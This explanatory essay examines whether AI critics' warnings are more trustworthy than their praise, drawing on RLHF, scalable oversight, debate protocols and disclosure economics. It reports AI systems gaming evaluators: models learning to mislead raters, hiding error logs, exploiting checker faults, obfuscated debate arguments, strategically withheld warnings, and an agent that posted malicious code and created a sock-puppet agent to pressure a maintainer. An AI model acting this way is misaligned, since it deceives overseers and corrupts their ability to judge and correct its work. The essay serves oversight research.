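# Can AI persuade people that bad work is good, and are its warnings of flaws more reliable?

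## How people judge AI output, and where the question arose

People judge AI output during training, when their ratings of a system's answers shape what it produces later. They also judge it in use, when they decide whether to run a program that an AI wrote or rely on a report that it drafted. In both settings the evaluator, usually a person but sometimes a weaker AI, has to tell good work from bad and may get advice from another AI. The advising AI might persuade the evaluator that bad work is good, or that good work is bad, and one may be easier than the other.

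In July 2023, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan tentatively suggested that even if an AI can talk people into approving bad work, its claims that something is bad may be true more often than its claims that something is good, and easier to check. The guest, Leike, then co-led a team at OpenAI that worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Filan's suggestion matters because mistaken approval affects how AI systems are trained.

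### Training on approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's ratings to shape an AI's behaviour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described an early version in which a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The robot began by moving at random. Now and then a person watched two short clips of its movements and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The software found the reward function, a formula for scoring behaviour, that best explained those choices. It then adjusted the robot's behaviour to raise the score. The robot learned the backflip from about 900 choices, which took less than an hour of a person's time.

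For language models, Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, sets out three steps:

1. Developers train a model that can follow a user's questions.
2. People compare the model's outputs, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which ones people prefer.
3. The first model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the first model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

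RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Developers also train models to imitate example answers, and on mathematics and code they often replace the human rater with an automatic checker, such as a set of tests that a program must pass.

These three steps measure whether a person liked an answer, or whether the reward model predicts that a person would, rather than whether the answer is good. People usually like good answers, but as early as 2017 raters approved of a robot that only appeared to do its task. It was supposed to grasp an object, but it placed its hand between the object and the camera so that it looked as if it were grasping it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth.

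Leike, who collaborated on that research, described the general problem in a 2023 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. RLHF trains a system to avoid the mistakes that humans would find. "Don't write bugs" and "don't write bugs that humans find" fit the feedback equally well, and nobody knew which a model would learn. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) provides evidence that the model learns the second. After RLHF, it reports, people approved wrong answers more often, though the model had become no better at the task. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a November 2026 lecture at which Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of RLHF, and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called the method a temporary band-aid because it rewards a high score rather than actual help.

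### Two kinds of error

Suppose an evaluator rates 100 answers, 60 of them good and 40 bad. That sorting is the ground truth: the correct verdicts, established independently of the evaluator and of anyone advising the evaluator. The ratings might come out like this:

| | Evaluator approves | Evaluator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **60 good answers** | 54 | 6 (false rejections) |
| **40 bad answers** | 12 (false approvals) | 28 |

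A false approval means judging bad output to be good, and a false rejection means judging good output to be bad. This evaluator approves 30% of the bad answers and rejects 10% of the good ones. Of the 66 answers that earn a reward, 12 are bad.

If such mistakes are random, training can still work despite a surprising number of them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed this case mathematically for automatic checkers. They found that the outcome depends on the approval rate for good answers minus the approval rate for bad ones, here 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. While the difference is above zero, training moves the model towards good answers, though more slowly when the difference is smaller. At zero the model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. Their experiments on Python programming, with errors added artificially, showed the same turning point. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in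 *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, broadly agree that random errors mostly slow learning, but add that they also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. In the Python experiments, false approvals also did somewhat more harm than false rejections at the same difference in approval rates, with final scores of 14.6 and 16.0 respectively, compared with 20.8 for training without errors.

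However, evaluators' mistakes often follow a pattern, which the table doesn't show. Suppose the 12 falsely approved answers all conceal their failure in the same way, and the evaluator is fooled every time. The totals and the difference of 0.6 stay the same, but an answer that fails and conceals it this way is approved 12 times out of 12, while a good answer is approved 54 times out of 60. The model then scores highest by failing and concealing it. If the six rejected good answers instead share an odd layout, the model can avoid those rejections by changing the layout while still answering correctly.

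Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran experiments much like this thought experiment. They trained models on sums of decimal numbers and built specific faults into the automatic checker. When the checker rejected correct answers in one common mathematical format, the models abandoned the format and reached a similar final score, but took longer. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled, and the model ended up getting 64.3% of sums right, against 85.6% with a sound checker. When the word was "python" instead, the model got only 0.6% right. It had learned to write something that looked like computer code and attach an arbitrary number. A low rate of false approvals at the start did not prevent such failures, since the model could learn to trigger the fault more and more often.

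These results do not carry over directly to human raters, who would presumably grow suspicious long before reading "Certainly" for the thousandth time. But people also make systematic mistakes, especially when they cannot see all of the work they are judging. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled an evaluator who sees only part of what an AI did. In their example, an AI assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the user. If the user takes a log without errors as a good sign, training rewards the assistant for hiding errors, a behaviour they call deceptive inflation.

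They also describe what happens when the evaluator tends to underrate good work. The model learns to spend effort on making a good impression, for instance by filling the log with needless detail, which they call overjustification. They prove that when training on such partial views fails to produce the best possible behaviour, the result shows at least one of the two faults. False rejections can therefore do harm too. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker's ordinary false rejections left a model with a score of 51.82 on its test, against 54.46 once the researchers had corrected them. But that loss is modest, and the worst outcomes in these studies come from false approvals that a model can learn to produce. In training, at least, it seems worth accepting some extra false rejections to eliminate those approvals.

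### Help from a second AI

Better evaluators are the obvious remedy, but people do not improve as fast as AI does. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) gives finding every bug in a large body of code and every factual error in a long essay as examples of hard evaluation tasks. If raters regularly miss some errors in such tasks, models may learn to produce output that looks good but contains those errors. Automatic evaluators also fall behind. One checker in Gupta and Joshi's survey rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

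Researchers therefore proposed giving the evaluator an AI assistant, an approach they call scalable oversight. In the interview with Filan, Leike presented RLHF as the simplest case, with no assistant, and a model that writes critiques, or statements that each name a specific flaw, as the next step up.

Checking an assistant's endorsement is a different job from checking its criticism. An evaluator who hears that a program is correct can either believe it or go through the program again. An evaluator who hears that the program crashes when the list of customers is empty can try an empty list. That input is a witness, meaning evidence that lets someone confirm the flaw directly. Leike's broader view that evaluating work is easier than producing it relies on cases like this one. The effects of mistakes also differ. A mistaken endorsement pushes the evaluator towards approving bad work, while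 a false alarm, a critique that names a flaw that isn't there, pushes them towards rejecting good work.

An endorsement can also be part of a deception. According to Field, Christiano's example at the 2026 lecture was a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. When the software's maintainer stood in the way, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

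### The exchange between Filan and Leike

In 2023, Filan raised the concern that critics trained on human ratings might go wrong too. RLHF goes wrong because people reward what sounds good. If people also rate the critiques, a model could learn to write "pseudo-critiques" that merely sound good. People would then train the next critic with that model's help, and the process might settle on criticism that is persuasive but empty. Leike called the concern valid and said experiments could measure how large the effect is.

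In the experiment Leike had in mind, somebody deliberately makes an answer worse. An evaluator sees either the original or the altered version and has to say whether there is a flaw. The experiment works without an answer key, and the original need not be perfect. This appealed to Leike because the task he most wanted to supervise, alignment research, has no answer key and its experts disagree.

Filan asked whether this escaped the problem, since a model trained to tell flawed answers from sound ones might only be learning what *seems* like a problem to people. Leike replied that an AI could introduce the flaws, which would provide ground truth as long as people could trust that the altered version really was worse. They could check that by verifying the stated reason why it was worse, which he thought was a lot easier.

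Filan generalized this into a hope that, although an AI may be able to make people think that bad things are good, perhaps "if the AI makes you think something's bad, it is actually bad". He added that an AI's claim that a change has degraded the work may be easier to check. Leike saw the point and granted that "ground truth" was the wrong term, "just as nothing really is truly ground truth". But he said there were still various ways to become very confident that the altered version was worse without making the flaw any easier for the evaluator to find. The interview then moved on to other methods.

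Leike's last remark matters because someone who plants a flaw can compare both versions and has an account of the change, while an evaluator who receives a warning about ordinary AI output has only one version and an allegation. Confidence in the first situation does not automatically extend to the second. A listener had already questioned the experiment itself when Leike presented it in a February talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023). The listener objected that a model might detect only that somebody had altered the text, whether or not the alteration did any damage. Leike agreed that this could be a difficulty.

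Leike's later wording is more careful. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), he describes the altered answer as "most likely worse" and warns that natural-looking flaws are hard to make. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote that people could still read and understand what models produced. But he said research on scalable oversight had made little progress on hard tasks without a clear standard of correctness, although his team had spent much of 2025 on it.

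### Three claims in one hope

Filan's hope was a passing remark in a conversation, and it runs together three claims that could easily come apart.

One claim is that confirming a flaw someone has pointed out is easier than confirming that there are none. Whether this is true depends on the task. The evidence for it comes from the theory of proof and computation, and from measuring how quickly and accurately people can check a specific allegation. The claim could be true even if every warning an AI gave were false, since an evaluator might find that out quickly.

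Another claim is that AI advisers' warnings are true more often than their praise. To test this, researchers need to know which work is actually bad, then count how many warnings and endorsements are right. The result depends heavily on how much of the work is bad. Suppose an honest assistant condemns 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and endorses the rest. On the 100 answers above, it would issue 38 warnings, 32 of them correct (84%), and 62 endorsements, 54 of them correct (87%). If only 10 of the 100 answers were bad, the same assistant, with the same error rates, would issue 17 warnings, 8 of them correct (47%), and 83 endorsements, 81 of them correct (98%). An adviser with something to gain from the verdict could make these percentages much higher or lower.

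The remaining claim is that people respond to warnings more accurately than to praise, acting on true warnings and dismissing false ones. Only an experiment on evaluators can settle this, and it has to include true and false examples of both warnings and praise. If every warning in a study were true, an evaluator who believed every warning would get a perfect score.

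## Why one flaw is easier to check than the absence of flaws

Someone who claims that 8051 is not prime can point out that 83 × 97 = 8051, which anyone with a calculator can confirm in seconds. A claim that 8053 is prime can't be confirmed with a single multiplication like this. The obvious check is to divide 8053 by every prime up to its square root, because a number that isn't prime has a prime factor in that range. That takes 24 divisions, and the checker can't leave any out. A checker who used the same method on 8051 but stopped after 20 divisions would wrongly conclude that it is prime, because the first prime that divides it is 83, the 23rd to be tried.

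Testing a program is lopsided in the same way. Suppose a program sorts lists of numbers but deletes repeated entries by mistake. It may pass a thousand tests on lists without repeats, but if it returns 1, 3 when given 3, 1, 3, that one result proves it wrong. Random tests can miss rare failures. A program that fails on one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of passing a thousand random tests, and a program that its author has rigged to fail on a single secret input will pass almost any number of them.

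A single example is enough to prove that a flaw exists, here a pair of factors or a short list. Proving that there are no flaws is harder because it means ruling out every way of going wrong on every input, including ways that nobody has thought of.

### Witnesses and certificates

Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how much work they take, has names for this difference. A problem belongs to the class P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate, which is a short piece of evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, however long it took to find. It belongs to the class coNP if every "no" answer has one.

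Suppose a host has to obey hundreds of rules such as "invite Ann, or invite Carl, or leave out Bob". If some guest list satisfies all the rules, that list is the certificate. If no list does, the host may have to rule out every possible list. Computer scientists generally believe that no kind of short certificate would work for all such cases.

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) used a version of this puzzle to train models to write critiques. Each critique named one rule that a proposed solution broke. If the puzzle has 500 rules, a person can confirm the critique by reading one rule but must read all 500 to approve the solution. Reading them all is tedious but possible, so criticism only saves effort here. Its advantage is far greater when the claim being checked is that no solution exists.

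If evaluators can quickly confirm any real flaw in a kind of work once somebody names it, then "is this work flawed?" is a question in NP and "is it flawless?" is in coNP. Flawlessness is not always hard to establish, though. The classes describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, and some problems have short certificates for both answers. Every prime number, for example, has a short certificate, although it is less obvious than the pair of factors that shows a number is composite, so the 24 divisions above come from using a crude method rather than from the question itself.

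### A witness against the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 a counterexample disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return just as many, using formulas built from sums and products. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map is reversible, so two different inputs can never give the same output.

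On July 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a map of three numbers for which this fails, and credited it to Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point. It is easy to check by hand that the last of the map's three formulas, 2x − 3x²y − x³z, has the same value at all three. At (1, −3/2, 13/2) it is 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0, at (−1, 3/2, 13/2) it is −2 − 4.5 + 6.5 = 0, and at (0, 0, −1/4) every term is zero. Checking the other two formulas and the determinant takes a little longer.

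In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao called this "an extremely quick verification". Finding the map was much harder. More than a thousand coefficients had to cancel at once, and Tao thought a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians independently verified the result.

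Mathematicians had approved wrong proofs of the conjecture before. MathWorld's *Jacobian Conjecture* reports that at least five published proofs were wrong. In 2004 the mathematician Mel Hochster endorsed a new proof of the two-variable case in an email that Agol (2004) forwarded as *lectures on Jacobian conjecture*. He had spent about a hundred hours checking every detail and concluded, "It is correct." According to an editor's comment on Wikipedia's *Talk:Jacobian conjecture*, Hochster later confirmed that the proof's author had retracted it soon after the announcement and was still trying to repair a flaw.

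The comparison is imperfect because the counterexample uses three variables, and the two-variable case was still open in the summer of 2026. But the same difference applies there, since ruling out counterexamples means covering every possible case, while an actual counterexample could be checked on its own. A 2022 result established that any two-variable counterexample must involve a polynomial of degree 108 or more. According to MathWorld, a computer calculation from July 2026 would raise that bound to 125, but only if an earlier list of possible cases was complete and the calculation's author had copied it correctly. The author asked for outside review before anyone treated the new bound as established.

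### From critics to debates

Saunders and colleagues also use the complexity classes to compare ways of training AI. They treat the human as a computer limited to polynomial time and the model as one without limits. A model trained to imitate people's answers can only learn to solve problems that people can solve, which corresponds to P. If people judge the model's answers instead, it can learn to solve problems in NP and coNP, because people only have to recognise a good answer or a flaw.

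With a model that writes critiques, the task becomes finding an answer to which nobody can raise an objection that a human would accept. The human only has to judge whether particular objections are sound, not establish that the answer has no flaws. In a discussion they label highly speculative, Saunders and colleagues suggest that such a model could even reveal flaws that nobody knew to look for. For example, if no human had discovered a common security vulnerability, people could not label code that contained it, but they might be able to verify the vulnerability once a model pointed it out.

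The analogy comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed training two AIs to argue before a human judge. The paper writes a single answer followed by a single objection as ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that there is an answer x to the question q such that, for every objection y, the human H still accepts x. More rounds add more alternations of "there is" and "for every". With enough rounds, perfect debaters could lead a polynomial-time judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

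In one of their examples, Alice states how many primes there are below one million, and Bob knows the number is wrong. The judge can't count them all, so Alice gives the count for each half of the range, and Bob names a half where the count is false. They repeat this with the half Bob named, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge then checks whether it is prime. If Alice had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no false count to name.

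"AI safety via debate" bases its proposal on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper treats whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question, and one of its examples shows why. Asked where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Alice's objection seemed to rule out Bali, but it had a flaw of its own. A critique in ordinary language settles a question only if the evaluator can check it without another critic.

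Some questions may never come down to anything that simple. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) gives choosing a restaurant or an immigration policy as examples where misleading arguments could let a compelling lie win. Rejecting bad work is also different from confirming what is wrong with it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that most research on AI-assisted evaluation measures only whether the judge reached the right verdict. If a judge rejects a flawed proof because of a step that is actually fine, such a study counts that as a success, although nobody has found the flaw.

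### Evaluating work and producing it

In the essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike applies the principle that evaluation is easier than generation to much more than bugs. For example, sports fans can tell who is winning a match they could never play in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build.

Academic research is the example closest to the work that Leike wants to supervise. Leike estimates that writing a paper for the machine learning conference NeurIPS takes at least 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12. Review committees agreed with each other on 77% of decisions to accept or reject, which is only modestly better than the 62.5% expected if two committees each accepted a quarter of the papers at random. Still, the reviewers detected some real differences between papers with about a hundredth of the effort it took to write them.

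The principle only partly supports Filan's hope, because it compares judging work with producing it, not warnings with praise. Checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one, but it takes about a minute whether the solution is right or wrong. So evaluation can be easy even when criticism isn't much easier to check than praise.

Leike also lists exceptions. Writing a signature is easier than telling whether one is genuine. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether a string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements need expensive laboratory equipment to tell whether the pills contain what the label lists, and Leike notes that low-quality products often flood such markets.

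Two further exceptions matter more for AI. The first is work designed to pass inspection. For example, someone can plant a backdoor in an AI model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and an evaluator who doesn't know this trick would see nothing wrong with the training code. The second is code that an evaluator can't safely run, for instance because it might attack the computer it runs on. Leike thinks rewriting such code from scratch could be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it. Warnings also lose some of their advantage here. A failing input is strong evidence because anyone can try it, but if the program is too dangerous to run, the evaluator has to trace by hand what it would do with that input, and may make mistakes.

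### Flaws that are hard to demonstrate

Some real flaws can't be shown by pointing to a short passage. Suppose a 300-page safety report never mentions an important risk. To confirm the omission, an evaluator has to check all 300 pages, where the risk might appear under another name. Like "nothing is wrong", "something is missing" is a claim about the whole document. Naming the missing item helps, and in short texts it can be enough. In an example from Saunders and colleagues, a model summarised a story's setting as a medieval kingdom, and the critique said that the summary should have mentioned that the setting was a video game. Anyone who has read the story can confirm that.

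Flaws are harder to check when their harm takes years to appear. Leike describes an imaginary AI that predicts human biology very well but can't explain its predictions. It could design a drug that nobody can confirm is safe, because trials would reveal only the side effects that appear quickly. If a second AI correctly warned that the drug causes harm after twenty years, evaluators would find that warning as hard to check as the claim that the drug is safe.

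In matters of taste or trained intuition, a critic may recognise a flaw without being able to say what it is. Saunders and colleagues mention someone who knows how to smile for a photograph but can't explain why another person's smile looks inauthentic. Recchia and colleagues give the example of a language model that correctly predicts which word is most likely to come next in a text but can't explain all the patterns behind the prediction. If another word is easier to defend, training by debate could teach the model to choose that word over the more accurate one.

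Even a bug can be hard to demonstrate. Participants at Leike's February 2023 talk discussed programs in which showing that a bug exists requires a complicated test case. That test case may contain bugs of its own, and the evaluator may need another assistant to check it.

### When nobody can find the false step

Bob could always name the false half in the prime-counting debate because the theory assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that a conclusion is false without knowing where the argument for it fails. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this in debates between people about physics questions. A debater defending a wrong answer could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

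A dishonest debater can defend an answer by picking a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right, has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong, and sounds like something an honest debater would say. The debater then argues for that claim in the same way, and repeats this many times. Eventually the argument contains enough false but plausible claims to defend almost anything, and even the dishonest debater may not know which ones are false.

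Leike uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. Suppose an AI claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. The AI divides the range of possible factors into intervals and asserts, for each interval, that it contains no factor. At least one assertion is false, but an opponent would have to find a factor to identify which. RSA encryption is secure only because finding such factors is so difficult.

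The opponent can still be sure that the number isn't prime, because some tests don't involve finding factors. If n is a prime greater than 2, dividing 2ⁿ⁻¹ by n always leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2¹⁴ = 16,384 by 15 leaves a remainder of 4, so 15 isn't prime, although the calculation doesn't reveal its factors, 3 and 5. Practical tests refine this idea.

In this example the opponent can show the judge the test. As described above, short certificates exist both for primes and for composites. Leike similarly argues that humans can learn how the tests work and accept the result as evidence. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat a debate either. They worry about questions where the honest debater knows the answer from long experience and can't turn that knowledge into an argument a layperson could follow.

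An obfuscated argument looks much like a sound one to a judge, because almost all of its steps are correct. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false, a judge who examines 20 at random will miss it 98% of the time. The honest opponent doesn't help much, because according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), it can do no better than guess at random where the false step is.

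This weakens the case for trusting warnings. An honest critic of an obfuscated argument would say that there must be a mistake somewhere but that it is too hard to find. A dishonest critic can say the same about a sound argument of 1,000 steps. Without a location or some other evidence, the judge can't tell whether the warning is true.

### Asking for evidence instead of a flaw

Leike answers that the assistant can point out missing evidence without finding the flaw itself. Suppose an AI writes a program that works only if a certain number is prime, but gives no evidence that the number is prime. Once the assistant points this out, the evaluator rejects the program, whether the AI was trying to sneak in a bug or had a correct intuition that it couldn't explain. In the second case the evaluator loses a good program, and Leike accepts that such losses could be substantial.

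*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) turns a similar idea into a set of rules with a mathematical guarantee. Alice, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only has to state how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a question that a human can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob's estimates are, but only if she correctly says which way they are off.

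Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice will most likely pick a true one, so Bob's estimate for it is off by only ten percentage points. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point. Alice therefore gains little from an argument whose flaw nobody can find, though it could have won under the older rules.

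Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can, on average, avoid losing to any dishonest Alice, using computing effort comparable to hers. However, the bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round. For ten subclaims, this factor is about a billion, so the guarantee is useful only for arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

The new rules also require an honest Alice to make a stable argument, one in which small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of all studies find that a drug works, there is still a majority even if a few studies turn out to be worthless. A chain of 100 steps that must all be correct is much more fragile. If each step has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance that at least one is. Alice can lose with such an argument even when it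 is true, because the judge can't distinguish it from a false one.

Both proposals let the evaluator reject work without a demonstrated flaw, and require whoever wants approval to supply evidence that can withstand checking. They don't make a hidden flaw easier to demonstrate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for code, Alice would have to provide good tests, while Bob could cast doubt on the parts where bugs are likely without finding one. Both proposals also lead to more false rejections.

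### Approvals that come with a certificate

Proofs are the traditional way to show that something holds in every case, but people make mistakes when checking them. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein keeps a list of errors in published security proofs. One proof on the list appeared in 2004, and two researchers pointed out an error in it in 2018. An early version of the paper on prover-estimator debate also defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three of its authors later found and fixed the error.

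Computers can do much of this checking. A proof assistant is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Leike mentions proofs checked this way as an example of AI work that people could use safely, since it wouldn't matter how the AI found them or what it was trying to achieve. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz published *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), which checks the new map in the proof assistant Isabelle.

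Proof assistants help more with claims about every possible case than with counterexamples, which are easy to check without them. For the sorting program, someone could prove that the output is in order for every list of any length, which no amount of testing can establish. The evaluator could then approve the program on this point without trusting the AI that wrote the proof, because the proof assistant checks it.

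The evaluator must still decide whether the theorem describes what users want. If the theorem requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Requiring every number in the input to appear in the output excludes that program, but still allows the one that deletes repeats. The theorem has to require that each number app
ears exactly as often in the output as in the input. No proof assistant can establish that this is the right requirement. But a few lines are easier to judge than a whole program, and critics can again offer witnesses. A useless program that satisfies the stated conditions immediately shows that they are inadequate.

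Some approvals have certificates without any formal proof. One listener at Leike's talk gave the example of digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. The Jacobian counterexample is another case. The same short calculation that confirms it as a fatal criticism of the conjecture also gives someone grading Fable's work a reason to approve.

A claim is therefore easy to check when it comes with specific evidence that an evaluator can verify, whether it is praise or criticism. Warnings still have an advantage in much ordinary work, because work must meet many requirements to be good, and one clear failure is enough to show that it isn't. They lose that advantage when the critic can say only that an argument breaks down somewhere or that a plan feels wrong. The evaluator then has to trust the critic or investigate from scratch, just as with unsupported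 praise.

Confirming a flaw may not settle whether the work is bad. A spelling mistake on page 40 quickly proves that a report isn't perfect, but it is no reason to reject the report. Saunders and colleagues had people grade each flaw as minor, medium, major or critical, with each grade meant to be about twice as severe as the one before. Such grades rarely come with evidence that is easy to check, so an evaluator can verify every flaw on a critic's list and still be wrong about whether the work deserves approval.

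## What an adviser can gain by praising, criticising or staying silent

An evaluator can check a flaw that a critic reports, but not one that the critic found and did not report. To see how much this matters, suppose again that an honest critic flags 80% of bad outputs and 10% of good ones, and that 300 of 1,000 outputs are bad. A flagged output then has a 77% chance (240 out of 310) of being bad, and an unflagged output has a 91% chance (630 out of 690) of being good.

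The second column shows what happens if the critic withholds half of its true warnings:

| Out of 1,000 outputs | Honest critic | Critic that withholds half its true warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs with a flag | 240 | 120 |
| Good outputs with a flag | 70 | 70 |
| Bad outputs without a flag | 60 | 180 |
| Good outputs without a flag | 630 | 630 |
| Chance that a flag is right | 77% | 63% |
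| Chance that silence is right | 91% | 78% |

A critic's precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. If the evaluator checks every flag and dismisses the 70 false alarms, precision rises to 100% in both columns, but recall doesn't change. The evaluator then approves 760 outputs with the honest critic, of which 60 are bad, and 880 with the other critic, of which 180 are bad.

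The evaluator may not notice the difference, because a low count of confirmed flaws could mean that the work is good or that the critic stayed silent about some flaws. Checking the second critic's flags confirms 120 flaws per 1,000 outputs, but an honest critic would produce the same number if only 15% of the outputs were bad.

By staying silent, a critic can win approval for bad work even from an evaluator who knows that it withholds warnings. Suppose the evaluator approves any output that is at least 75% likely to be good. Without a critic, every output has a 70% chance of being good, so the evaluator approves nothing. A critic that gains from approvals could hide 150 of its 240 true warnings. That would leave 840 outputs without a warning, of which 630, exactly 75%, would be good. The evaluator would then have reason to approve all 840, including 210 bad ones that the critic had endorsed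 only by its silence, without making any statement that could be checked.

The damage is smaller if the evaluator decides first. *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets* (2025), a paper about buyers who judge goods from imperfect signals, calls information that turns an acceptance into a rejection a negative override, and information that does the reverse a positive override. Suppose an evaluator working alone approves 630 of the good outputs and 90 of the bad ones, and the critic may attempt only negative overrides, by objecting to outputs the evaluator has already approved. A silent critic leaves the 90 mistakes in place but can't add any, because it isn't allowed to argue for an output. However, nobody can reverse the evaluator's rejection of the other 70 good outputs. The protection also depends on the evaluator reading as carefully with a critic as without one.

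### Praise that costs nothing

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that carry no direct penalty and that the listener can't verify. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed an adviser who knows more than the decision-maker and may prefer a different outcome. They found that the adviser in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

For example, suppose the quality of an output is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The evaluator wants to give the grade it deserves, and the adviser wants a grade 10 points higher. If the evaluator believed exact figures, the adviser would inflate them. The adviser can credibly convey only whether the quality is above or below 30, and the evaluator responds with the middle of that range, which is 65 if the quality is above 30 and 15 if it is below. For an output of quality 30, the adviser wants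 a grade of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. Below 30, the adviser does better by admitting that the output is poor, and above 30, by saying that it is good. If the adviser wanted a grade 25 or more points higher than deserved, its statements would carry no information.

In this example bad news is more precise than good news, since it narrows the quality down to a range of 30 points instead of 70. Whether this supports Filan's hope depends on which way the adviser leans. If the adviser wanted grades 10 points too low, the dividing line would be at 70 and its praise would be more precise. The more informative message here is the one that goes against the adviser's interest. That is a reason to pay attention to warnings from an AI that gains from approval, but not from one that gains from rejection.

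According to lecture slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare, an adviser with the same interests as the listener can reveal everything they know through talk alone, but an adviser with directly opposed interests is no more useful to the listener than meaningless talk.

### When scepticism forces disclosure

An adviser can hide a witness, such as a failing input, but can't make one up. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from evidence that advisers can withhold but not fake to claims that they can freely invent (cheap talk). A typical critique contains both. Anyone can try the failing input, but the claim that the failure will matter to users is much closer to cheap talk.

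*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can hide any of them but can't misreport them. A buyer who can tell that data are being hidden assumes they are unfavourable, so the salesman does best to reveal everything.

Suppose an adviser has run a trusted test on a program and can show the evaluator the score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If the evaluator took silence to mean an average score of 50, the adviser would reveal every score above 50. Silence would then mean a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so the adviser would reveal scores above 25 too. The same reasoning repeats until the adviser can hide only a score of zero. The evaluator therefore gets all the information just by being sceptical of silence, even though the adviser would prefer to hide most of it.

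Milgrom noted that this requires the buyer to be able to verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold news that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. One answer is that investors can't tell whether a manager has any news. As Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017) explain in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a manager with bad news can then stay silent and look like one with none.

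In the test example, suppose there is a 50% chance that the adviser never ran the test, and the evaluator can't find out whether it did. The adviser now hides every score below about 41. The hidden scores and the untested programs together average 41, so a careful evaluator gives a program 41 when the adviser is silent, even if its hidden score was 5. If the adviser runs the test 90% of the time, it can still hide every score below 24.

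A critic that looks for flaws is always in this position, since an honest search can find nothing. Unlike Milgrom's salesman, who can show favourable data when his product is good, a critic that found nothing has no finding to show. It can describe its search, for example by listing the tests it ran, but this rarely rules out a flaw elsewhere. If the evaluator treated every silence as a hidden flaw, it would reject everything, including the 630 good outputs.

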